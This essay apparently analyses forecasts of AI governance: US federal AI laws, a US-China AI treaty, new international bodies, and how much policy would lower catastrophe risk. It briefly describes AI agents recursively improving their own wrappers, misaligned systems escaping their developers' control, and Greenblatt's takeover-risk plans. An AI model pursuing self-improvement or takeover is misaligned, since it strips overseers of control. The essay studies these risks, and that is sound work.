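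Two other forecasts for 2025 were higher. Metaculus listed a question about a federal bill on AI regulation at 5%, with 126 forecasters, beside its *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year* was priced at 25 cents when $60,589 had been traded. Quiver Quantitative, a market data site, recorded 6% for the same contract, apparently later. Kalshi's rules were much looser for 2025 than for 2026. Any law "regulating AI" would count, such as one limiting how people could use it, so a trader could have argued that the TAKE IT DOWN Act was enough.

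The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. RAND's 1% forecast scores 0.0001. If the Metaculus and Kalshi questions also resolved as no, the 5% forecast scores 0.0025, the 6% forecast scores 0.0036 and the 25% forecast scores 0.0625.

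These scores overstate the forecasters' skill because they all depend on one outcome, which was easy to predict. Congress passes a small fraction of the bills its members introduce, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have said 1% and matched RAND's crowd. One result is also weak evidence of who forecast better. A forecaster who said 1% gave a 99% chance to what happened, and one who said 25% gave it 75%, so the outcome favours the first by 0.99 to 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1. Strong evidence would require several such questions.

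A proper test of these forecasters would include rules that passed. Someone who had given a 1% chance to each of the EU, California and New York laws would have scored 0.98 on each, close to the worst possible score of 1. The forecasts above cover only US federal rules, and none were adopted in 2025, so they can't show whether the forecasters would have predicted a law that passed.

Congress has surprised people before. According to an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, nobody in January 2020 would have predicted that Congress was about to drop its priorities and pass several multi-trillion-dollar packages. A year later, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which the essay calls the first law concerning AI, became law as part of the annual defence bill when Congress overrode Trump's veto. A forecaster who only estimated each AI bill's chance of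 passing on its own could easily have missed it.

### The new Congress

The defence bill is again a likely vehicle. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the weeks after the midterms, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both backed adding restrictions on AI chip exports to the bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. The ban would be binding and would directly affect who can train frontier models, but it would probably not count as a yes on Polymarket or Metaculus, because it restricts hardware and imposes no safety requirement on developers. Kalshi's export clause covers AI software and products that use large language models, so a chip ban probably wouldn't count there either.

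Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ended on 3 January. In late November, about four months after he introduced it, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring expect them to press for frontier safety legislation, and an exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The bills range from the FRONTIER Act to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against its risks. Without Trump's signature, any of them would need two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.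 Trahan may already be losing her main Republican ally on the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues say she might advance her new version of the bill without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes.

Longer-term forecasts are scarce and differ. In the second half of 2025, 104 Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that the United States would adopt a law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a RAND study by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), reported a low perceived likelihood of comprehensive federal measures within five to ten years but gave no number. Both could be right, since one executive order requiring safety checks would be far from a comprehensive regime.

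The 35% is harder to reconcile with the more recent 21%. Spread evenly over the period to January 2029, it comes to about 12% a year, whereas forecasters in July 2026 gave 21% for the five months left in that year. Forecasters may have become more optimistic as the White House discussed vetting models and Congress began to write frontier bills, or the two forecasts may simply come from different people answering differently worded questions. Both forecasts were made before the midterms, which make Congress more likely to pass a bill. But the president opposed regulation in September, and his term lasts for the whole period that the 35% covers.

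## How likely do forecasters think an international agreement is?

National laws can't bind developers everywhere, so limiting frontier AI worldwide would take an agreement that includes both the United States and China. In June 2026, 31 people on Metaculus gave a 12% chance that the two countries will sign a treaty before 2030 to control or monitor AI development. Forecasts of a new international AI body were higher in mid-2026, between 35% and 49%, but such a body could exist without China.

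### Signing a treaty and being bound by it

Metaculus has two questions about a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* resolves yes only if both countries are party to one. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only that they sign one.

A signature doesn't normally bind a country until its government ratifies the treaty, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. Countries that did the same with an AI treaty would have signed it without becoming members, so the chance of signing should be at least as high as the chance of membership.

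| Date | Outcome | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | both are party | 20% | 30% | 37% | no figure |
| July 2025 | both are party | 19% | 30% | 40% | no figure |
| October 2025 | both are party | 16% | 25% | no figure | 22 |
| January 2025 | both have signed | 35% | 59% | 71% | 19 |
| October 2025 | both have signed | 26% | 40% | 50% | 26 |
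| June 2026 | both have signed | 12% | 36% | 45% | 31 |

The October 2025 figures come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a set of eleven questions that includes both of these. They imply that if the two countries sign a treaty before 2030, there is about a 62% chance (16 ÷ 26) that both will have ratified it by then. That seems high, since a treaty signed in 2029 would have only months to get through the Senate. But different people answered the two questions, so the ratio may not reflect anyone's opinion.

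The June 2026 figures appear under the short title "US-China AI Treaty" in a list beside Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?* The title probably refers to the signing question, because the number of comments and the order of the dates match. If so, the chance of membership before 2030 should now be at most 12%, below the 16% forecasters gave in October 2025.

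Between January 2025 and June 2026, the forecast chance of signing before 2030 fell from 35% to 12%. Some of the drop is because less time remains. A 35% chance over five years, spread evenly, becomes about 26% when three and a half years are left. The rest of the drop, from 26% to 12%, means either that forecasters became more pessimistic or that more pessimistic people joined. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, so with 31 forecasters a few active ones can change the figure a lot.

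### Treaties that would limit frontier AI

A treaty only to monitor AI development would count on both of these questions. Forecasters give lower chances to agreements that set limits, and more people have answered those questions. In June 2026, 144 forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China will agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029, according to a list beside Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*. On another question, 110 forecasters gave a 5% chance that the two countries will sign a treaty before 2030 limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The 9% may be higher despite the earlier deadline because an agreement can be less formal than a treaty. A small workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy group, gave a transparency treaty a 16% chance.

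The most demanding proposal has a surprisingly high price. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* was at 23% in March 2026, for a moratorium by the end of 2033. The market has strict criteria:

- Governments must halt the training of frontier systems beyond a set threshold, or limit computation or capabilities tightly enough to prevent AGI-level systems.
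- They must enforce the limits, for example with inspections, chip controls or penalties.
- Either the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom all adopt the moratorium, or a smaller coalition adopts it and commits to enforcing it against the others. The coalition's threats may include cyber or military measures.

This is hard to reconcile with the Metaculus forecasts. Interpolating linearly between 12% before 2030 and 36% before 2035 gives about 31% for any signed US–China treaty by the end of 2033. For both forecasts to be right, about three-quarters of those treaties would have to amount to an enforced halt, unless a coalition without China is likely to achieve one. The market has only nine traders, who bet play money, and one comment under it reads "I hope so...", so the price may reflect what a few people would like to happen.

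Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* includes an option on the United States and China signing an agreement before 2027 that restricts frontier AI research to reduce extinction risks. In early March 2026, the option was at 9% with six traders. Three days later, it was at 6% with ten traders. Both prices are high compared with Metaculus' 9% for a similar agreement, because the Metaculus forecast allows two more years for it to happen.

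Manifold's *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* is about a proposed treaty that would set up a joint safety laboratory and an international commission, and ban large training runs outside the laboratory's control. The market resolves yes if at least one country ratifies the treaty by the end of 2030, even if the treaty never enters into force. A country with no AI industry could ratify it while giving up almost nothing, so even a high probability would be weak evidence that the ban will ever apply to a frontier developer.

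### New international bodies

The Metaculus question with the clearest membership rule is about whether a new international organisation focused on AI safety will form before 2029 with at least three members of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. It could resolve yes without China, which isn't in the G7. The forecast was about 46% in September 2025 and 49% in June 2026, with 90 forecasters. By July, the forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* had dropped to 35%, with 86 forecasters. The reasons listed beside it are mostly about American opposition, including that of David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, and don't explain why the forecast fell 14 points in a month.

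Forecasters have treated large swings in this number as normal. In September 2025, Metaculus ran a side question, *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), on whether the forecast would be above 52% eight days later. Participants gave this a 43% chance, and it didn't happen.

Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) is about a body to oversee transformative AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In December 2024, the forecast from 69 forecasters was 50%, and the middle half of them ranged from 20% to 65%. In June 2026, the forecast was 47% at one point and 42% at another.

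These numbers are odd beside the 12% for a treaty, which has the same deadline, the start of 2030. A 42% chance of the agency and a 12% chance that the United States and China sign a treaty imply at least a 30% chance of an agency without such a treaty. That could happen if, for instance, the United Nations set up an agency by resolution or a group of other countries founded one. But an agency without either power's agreement would have no way to inspect most frontier developers, so 42% is much too high an estimate of the chance of working international oversight.

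### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, six months after the two governments agreed to meet. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the nuclear statement wasn't a formal agreement.

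The Trump administration took up the subject again in September 2026. Negotiators discussed AI during trade talks that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Xi then visited Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by ChinaTechNews staff, prints both official texts, which are nearly identical and don't commit either government to any limits. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

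Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included this. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not permit it. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks.

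On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the Brazilian news magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* that the two sides had yet to settle the details of the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. In June 2026, 53 forecasters gave a 33% chance that the US government would maintain a list of AI safety incidents by 2030, which suggests that they don't take the American system for granted. Their forecast appears in a list beside Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit*.

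Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the US-China relationship could support. Other agreements with China are also moving slowly. In early December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described slow progress on a military accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing had announced after the September visit.

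All the forecasts above predate the September agreement, so they don't show whether it changed anyone's mind. The agreement doesn't meet the criteria of any of the treaty questions, but it could still be evidence about them. Someone who started with a 12% probability of a treaty, and thought the two governments were twice as likely to set up such a channel if a treaty was coming as if it wasn't, would move to about 21%. If they also thought Trump was half as likely to give his Shenzhen speech if a treaty was coming, they would be back at 12%.

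Two markets covered events closer to what happened. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel*, which had seven traders and $72 in volume. Its deadline was 22 May, four months before the September agreement. Manifold has a market on whether the US and China will commit to a shared safety benchmark by the end of 2027. Near-identical statements issued within 24 hours of each other can count if they have cabinet-level endorsement. The September texts were close to that form, but they don't mention a benchmark.

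### Deriving a probability step by step

In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023), Oliver Guest considered a specific agreement, CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial Intelligence Risks with Training Standards), which would regulate training runs to prevent catastrophes from misaligned AI. He thought such an agreement would need a "risk awareness moment", after which policymakers would worry enough about extreme risks for extreme measures to become possible.

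He gave a 40% chance that such moments would lead the United States and China to negotiate seriously and eventually succeed, provided no catastrophe came first. If they did, he expected an agreement to be signed about four years after the moment, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. He based the timeline on five groups of comparable cases, then adjusted it, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster.

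Guest left open whether there would be enough time. A follow-up report by another author tried to answer that, using these inputs:

1. Policy elites might already have reached a risk awareness moment, with a 44% chance in the United States and 57% in China. (The report's summary says 54% for China.)
2. If not, there was a 60% chance of one by 2026.
3. Negotiations would take Guest's four years, although the author's own first guess was one to two.
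4. The agreement would have a 70% chance of entering into force within six months, another estimate from Guest. Working inspections would take another six to twelve months.
5. Transformative AI, defined as software that could raise global growth from 2–3% to over 20% a year, had a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2045.

The author concluded that there was "at least a 40% chance" of adequate time to implement CHARTS before it became irrelevant. This figure is an overall judgement, not a calculation from the report's inputs. The two governments could have enough time and still not agree, so an agreement in time must be less likely than having enough time for one.

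Suppose there is a 60% chance of a risk awareness moment at the end of 2026. If negotiations then take four years, entry into force six months and the start of inspections another year, inspections begin in mid-2032. If the chance that transformative AI has arrived rises evenly from 10% in 2025 to 50% in 2045, it is about 25% by then. This gives a rough chance of 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%, that inspections start before transformative AI arrives, which fits the author's answer.

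The length of the negotiation has little effect on the estimate, which is 47% if negotiation takes two years and 40% if it takes eight. The chance of a risk awareness moment and the date of transformative AI matter much more. Halving the chance of a risk awareness moment halves the estimate. If there were an 80% chance that transformative AI arrived by mid-2032, the estimate would be 12%.

Forecasts since 2023 suggest that the median of 2045 for transformative AI was too late. In October 2025, 627 Metaculus forecasters expected AI that can write programs that program AI by April 2028. That is a lesser milestone than transformative AI, but someone who expected it by then would probably expect transformative AI before 2045. Another 332 forecasters expected about 32 months between the first weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI. If weak AGI prompted governments to start negotiating,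 and the negotiation took four years, it would end more than a year after superintelligent AI arrived.

The calculation also treats alarm and progress in AI as independent, but rapid progress is one of the most likely causes of alarm. Governments are therefore more likely to take the risk seriously when little time is left, so 45% is too high even on the report's own inputs.

It is harder to say whether the risk awareness moment has come, because neither report gives criteria for deciding. Guest was unsure whether one was happening at the time of writing, and it is still unclear. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The same week, the president, who would have to sign a treaty, rejected international rules. If the moment requires the White House, as well as some members of Congress,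 to see extreme measures as possible, it hasn't come in the United States, and Guest's four years haven't started.

### Is there a base rate from past treaties?

The usual way to check estimates like these is to ask how often similar agreements have happened. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. The speaker says parts of the proposed AI treaty have precedents, but it wouldn't be a normal treaty.

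The talk lists four successful treaties, but calculating a base rate also requires the number of times governments tried to restrict a dangerous technology and failed, and there appears to be no published count. Eight failures would make the success rate one in three, and 36 would make it one in ten. The rate would also depend heavily on how failures are defined, including whether to count proposals that never reached formal negotiations.

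Past treaties are more useful for checking the later steps. Guest gave a 70% chance that an agreement would enter into force within six months. The follow-up report used the Chemical Weapons Convention, the test-ban treaty and the Treaty on Open Skies as examples of how quickly verification bodies can start work. But the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force, Open Skies took almost ten, and the test-ban treaty never has. Treaties between two countries can be much quicker, such as the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles, which took about six months.

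The United States and China have never signed a bilateral arms-control treaty with each other, although both belong to several multilateral ones. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude probability for something that has never happened. It starts by treating every possible yearly chance of a treaty as equally likely. After *n* years without a treaty, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is then *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Based on the 48 years since the two countries established diplomatic relations, the chance of a treaty in the next three years is 3 ÷ 52, or about 6%. Based on only the three years since they agreed to talk about AI, it is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. This range is wide enough to include almost any reasonable forecast, including Metaculus' 12%.

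## How far would governance lower the risk if it succeeded?

A rule helps only if it lowers the risk, and *R* in the licence example is the size of that reduction. Few people have published estimates of *R*, and most of the estimates come from small groups. They range from no reduction to 68 percentage points. The groups were estimating the risk of different catastrophes, and most of their figures describe the kind of world in which a policy passes rather than the effect of the policy.

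### The 2023 workshop

Participants in the workshop that gave a US–China transparency treaty a 16% chance also estimated what a policy would achieve. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 professional forecasters and experts on AI or policy for the two-day workshop (Aldred, 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*).

The organisers wrote four scenarios for the year 2030. In one, society agrees to stop AI development at roughly the level of GPT-5 and enforces the limit. In another, an international non-profit controls a single system far ahead of all others. In the other two, companies compete, and the human population falls sharply or goes extinct. The experts listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers then wrote forecasting questions about US policies and agreements between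 companies that were relevant to the top twenty or so developments.

For some questions, forecasters estimated how likely a policy was if something else, such as an accident, happened first. For others, they estimated how likely a dangerous development was with and without a policy, and only these estimates provide information about *R*. Each published figure is the median of, on average, five or six answers, and Aldred warns that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience".

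The estimate most useful for *R* concerns recursive self-improvement by AI agents. Programs such as Auto-GPT, which wrap a language model in code that lets it call itself repeatedly in pursuit of a goal, had just appeared that spring. Participants worried that such an agent could improve its own wrapper, and that the better agent could then improve it further. One way to prevent this is a rule that stops models from sending requests to their own interfaces (APIs).

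Participants gave a 7% chance that such a rule would exist by 2027. They put the chance of recursive self-improvement through wrappers at 90% without the rule and 67% with it. The overall chance is therefore 0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90%, or 88.4%. If advocates raised the chance of adoption by 10 points, to 17%, the overall chance would fall by 2.3 points, to 86.1%.

Those percentage points measure the probability of recursive self-improvement, which is not itself a catastrophe. The workshop's median forecast was a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030. Even if every such catastrophe came through self-improving agents, only about one case of self-improvement in 44 would lead to one. Lowering the probability of self-improvement by 2.3 percentage points would then lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.05 percentage points, or 5 basis points.

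The 23-point gap may also be too large, given another forecast from the same workshop. Participants considered adding export controls that would ban anyone in the United States from open-sourcing a language model above a stated level of power. They gave a 5% chance that both policies would exist by 2027. They put the chance of recursive self-improvement at 60% with both policies and 90% with only one or neither.

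So five of the seven points of probability in which the API rule exists also include the export controls. For the average over all seven points to be 67%, the figure for the API rule alone has to be about 85%:

5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × 85% ≈ 67%

On this reading, the API rule alone lowers the chance of self-improvement by 5 or 6 points. If advocates won the API rule without the export controls, raising its chance of adoption by ten points would lower the chance of self-improvement by about half a point. The calculation is fragile, since it combines medians that may come from different people. But it suggests that the participants who said 67% were mostly picturing a government that had also taken other measures.

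### How the workshop's policy forecasts did

Most of the deadlines have passed or are about to.

| Forecast | Chance | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US requires reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | required in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| US restricts computing capacity by 2027 | 15% | no |
| US restricts models' calls to their own APIs by 2027 | 7% | no |
| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | arguably yes, in May 2024 |
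| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | yes |

Five months after Metaculus published the 15% forecast, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. If the question was whether the government would ever impose the requirement, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.72, which is very poor. If it was whether the requirement would be in force at the start of 2026, the score is 0.02.

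The joint statement is just as ambiguous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. A strict reader could say that a conditional promise with self-chosen thresholds constrains nothing. The ambiguity doesn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast gets 0.25 either way.

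The open-source forecast affects the estimates of *R*. Meta released a model roughly as good as GPT-4 in July 2024, and anyone can download it. Export controls set at that level would now achieve very little, whatever they might have achieved in 2023. It may also be too late for the API rule. Researchers have since built coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolding and score better afterwards. If that counts as recursive self-improvement through wrappers, the event the rule was meant to make less likely has already happened, and passing it now would not recover the 23 points.

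### Why a conditional forecast isn't the effect of a policy

In the licence example, subtracting one conditional forecast from the other gave the wrong sign, because Congress is more likely to pass a strict law after an accident. Participants in the workshop gave a 10% chance that the United States would limit the computation used in training runs by 2025, and a 30% chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. They reasoned that an accident would win support for policies that politicians had considered too extreme.

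The definition of a moderate catastrophe makes the link even tighter, because it requires that a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, lead a head of state, cabinet member or similar official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. So the 30% applies to worlds where at least one senior politician has already expressed concern.

Suppose an accident happens in 200 of 1,000 possible worlds, and the government adopts compute limits in 30% of those 200 and in 10% of the rest. Suppose also that an accident is a sign of a more dangerous world, so the later risk of a much worse catastrophe is 20% after an accident and 5% otherwise. Finally, suppose the limits cut that risk by a quarter wherever the government adopts them. Apart from the 10% and the 30%, these numbers are invented.

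| World | Number of worlds | Later catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, limits | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Accident, no limits | 140 | 28 | 20% |
| No accident, limits | 80 | 3 | 3.75% |
| No accident, no limits | 720 | 36 | 5% |

A forecaster who knows all this and is asked for the risk given compute limits should answer 12 in 140, or 8.6%. For the risk without limits, she should answer 64 in 860, or 7.4%. The limits therefore appear to raise the risk by about 1.1 points. But there would be 60 catastrophes if every world adopted them and 80 if none did, so the limits actually lower the risk by 2 points. Both of her forecasts are correct, but a donor wants to know how much adopting the limits would change the risk, and the difference between the forecasts doesn't measure that.

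The error can also go the other way. Some governments adopt limits because they are competent and take AI seriously, and they probably do other useful things too. The forecast with the policy then includes the benefit of those things, as the 67% for the API rule probably does. Without knowing which error is bigger, nobody can say whether a given pair of conditional forecasts overstates or understates *R*.

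A researcher can get better estimates by asking for all four risks in the table instead of two averages. She can also ask what the risk would be if a bill passed by one vote and if it failed by one vote, since the two worlds would otherwise be almost identical.

### Estimates of risk with and without a pause

The workshop's estimates stop at recursive self-improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people how various policies would change their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports the results. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and eleven experts concerned about AI. The two groups spent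 eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. At the end, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%.

Each participant estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and what the risk would be if each one happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate the risk if the event didn't happen. For example, if someone puts the overall risk at 20%, the chance of the event at 35%, and the risk given the event at 28%, then the risk without it must be 15.7% for the weighted average to be 20%.

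| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: risk if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% | 21.75% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| AI regulation | 18% | 27.77% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| International AI safety body including the US and China | 17% | 22.22% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| "Muehlhauser policies" | 20% | 22.86% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
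| US rule requiring tests before deployment | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The fourth row is named after Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who published twelve tentative ideas for US AI policy that April. All the figures are medians, so the two risks in a pair may come from different people.

The gap in risk between a world with a pause and one without is 12.75 percentage points for the concerned group and 0.01 for the sceptics. If these gaps were causal effects, raising the probability of a pause by 10 points would lower risk by about 1.3 points on the concerned group's estimates and 0.001 points on the sceptics'.

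In proportional terms, the two groups' estimates are much closer. The concerned group's risk is 35% lower with regulation than without it, and the sceptics' is 29% lower. For the international body, the reductions are 23% and 17%. The sceptics' figures are so small that rounding could account for much of their reduction. They think regulation would act on a much smaller risk, but there is no sign that they think it is useless. A donor who accepted these proportions could apply them to her own estimate of the risk. If her estimate were 5%, a reduction of about 30% would lower it by 1.5 percentage points.

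The pause is the exception, with a 59% reduction for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics. A six-month delay seems unlikely by itself to remove more than half of a risk spread over 77 years. The concerned participants were probably treating an enforced pause as evidence that governments had become able and willing to stop AI development, and could do so again.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". Participants could read that as asking how the event itself would change the risk, with everything else equal, or how likely catastrophe would seem once they learned that the event had happened. Based on the discussions, the researchers believe most people took it the second way, so they don't claim to know whether participants thought any given policy would be good or bad in itself.

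This may explain why required testing didn't change the median risk estimate in either group, though the concerned participants thought such a rule 80% likely by 2030 and the sceptics 10%. Testing might lower the risk by about as much as learning of a testing law would raise people's estimates of it. It's also possible that participants expected the tests to be weak or didn't think about the question for long. Most of the policy questions were "flash" forecasts, on which people spent ten minutes or less. The question on AI regulation was one of four on which they spent about an hour.

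Forecasts made in ten minutes can differ greatly from those made in an hour. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both ways about "escalating warning shots", two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In the quick version, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe after such events at 37%. In the slower version, it was 17%, which is lower than the same group's estimate without the warning shots. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Warning shots could plausibly raise or lower the estimated risk, because deaths caused by AI would show that the systems are dangerous and would also push governments to act. Rosenberg and colleagues take the discrepancy as a reason to doubt how robust any single forecast is.

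People may also be bad at predicting how much a policy would change their minds. The concerned participants generally expected to update little if particular policies passed. But six of them lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six said this was because of how policymakers and the public responded in those two months. One went from 60% to 30%. The researchers note that this seems inconsistent. If these people would really update more than the table shows, the gaps between its columns are too small, but even the corrected gaps wouldn't be causal effects.

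### Holding the danger fixed

The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, avoids part of this problem. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

The median expert's baseline was 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies had safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. These measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the estimate.

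This is closer to a causal estimate because the experts already knew how dangerous AI was when they considered the safeguards, so they couldn't infer anything more about the danger from them. The safeguards could still be evidence of something else, such as a government that is good at public health. The 0.85-point reduction applies only if AI has this capability. If there were a 20% chance of that by 2028, the expected reduction would be 0.17 points.

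The study's 0.4% figure assumes both the safeguards companies adopt on their own and the screening law, so it doesn't isolate the effect of governance. The law alone might achieve much less. The figure is also a poor guide to takeover risk because it measures misuse of AI. A screening rule works because someone who wants to make a virus has to buy the material from a supplier. There is no equivalent bottleneck for a misaligned system that its own developer is running.

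The experts' judgements about AI itself quickly became outdated. Most of them didn't expect a model to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it in April 2025. In mid-2025, the company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of an outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also said that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. Experiments can therefore correct forecasts of the danger, but nobody can run a similar trial on the effect of a treaty.

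### Greenblatt's five plans

The largest published estimate of what political will could achieve comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations with different levels of political will, and so different amounts of time and effort spent on preventing misalignment before AI becomes too powerful to control.

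| Plan | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | many governments, in strong cooperation | take about 10 years over a slow, controlled transition, with heavy investment in safety |
| B | the US government | secures a lead of 1 to 3 years for focused safety work |
| C | the leading AI company | spends its lead of 2 to 9 months on misalignment, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems |
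| D | a small team inside a company that mostly doesn't care | uses limited computing power to get research out and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | almost nobody | makes almost no dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt estimates the takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

The overall risk is the probability of each plan multiplied by the risk under it, added up over the five plans. Moving one percentage point of probability from one plan to another changes the overall risk by a hundredth of the difference between their risks, however likely the plans were to begin with. Moving a point from E to A therefore lowers the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. That move is four steps, so each step lowers the risk by 0.17 points on average, though some may lower it several times as much as others.

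Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, an approach that relies heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Moving from Plan E to Plan A is worth four average steps, so work that moves the world up one average step is the better choice if it is more than four times as easy as the full move. That seems plausible, given how unlikely forecasters think a treaty between the United States and China is. Much of the benefit of governance, in the broad sense that includes company rules, may therefore come from decisions made without a legislative vote.

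Governance alone doesn't account for the 68-point difference. Plan A lowers the risk because it gives researchers ten years to work on safety, and if they achieved nothing in that time, the treaty would mostly have postponed the takeover. Plan E has hardly any political will or technical work. The estimates therefore combine governance and technical work, as does the licence that needs a reliable test for dangerous models.

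They are also conditional estimates, so the difference between them may not equal the benefit of cooperation. The benefit is larger than 68 points if the great powers cooperate only after AI has done something frightening, because the worlds with Plan A are then more dangerous than average. It is smaller if they cooperate because their governments are unusually sensible.

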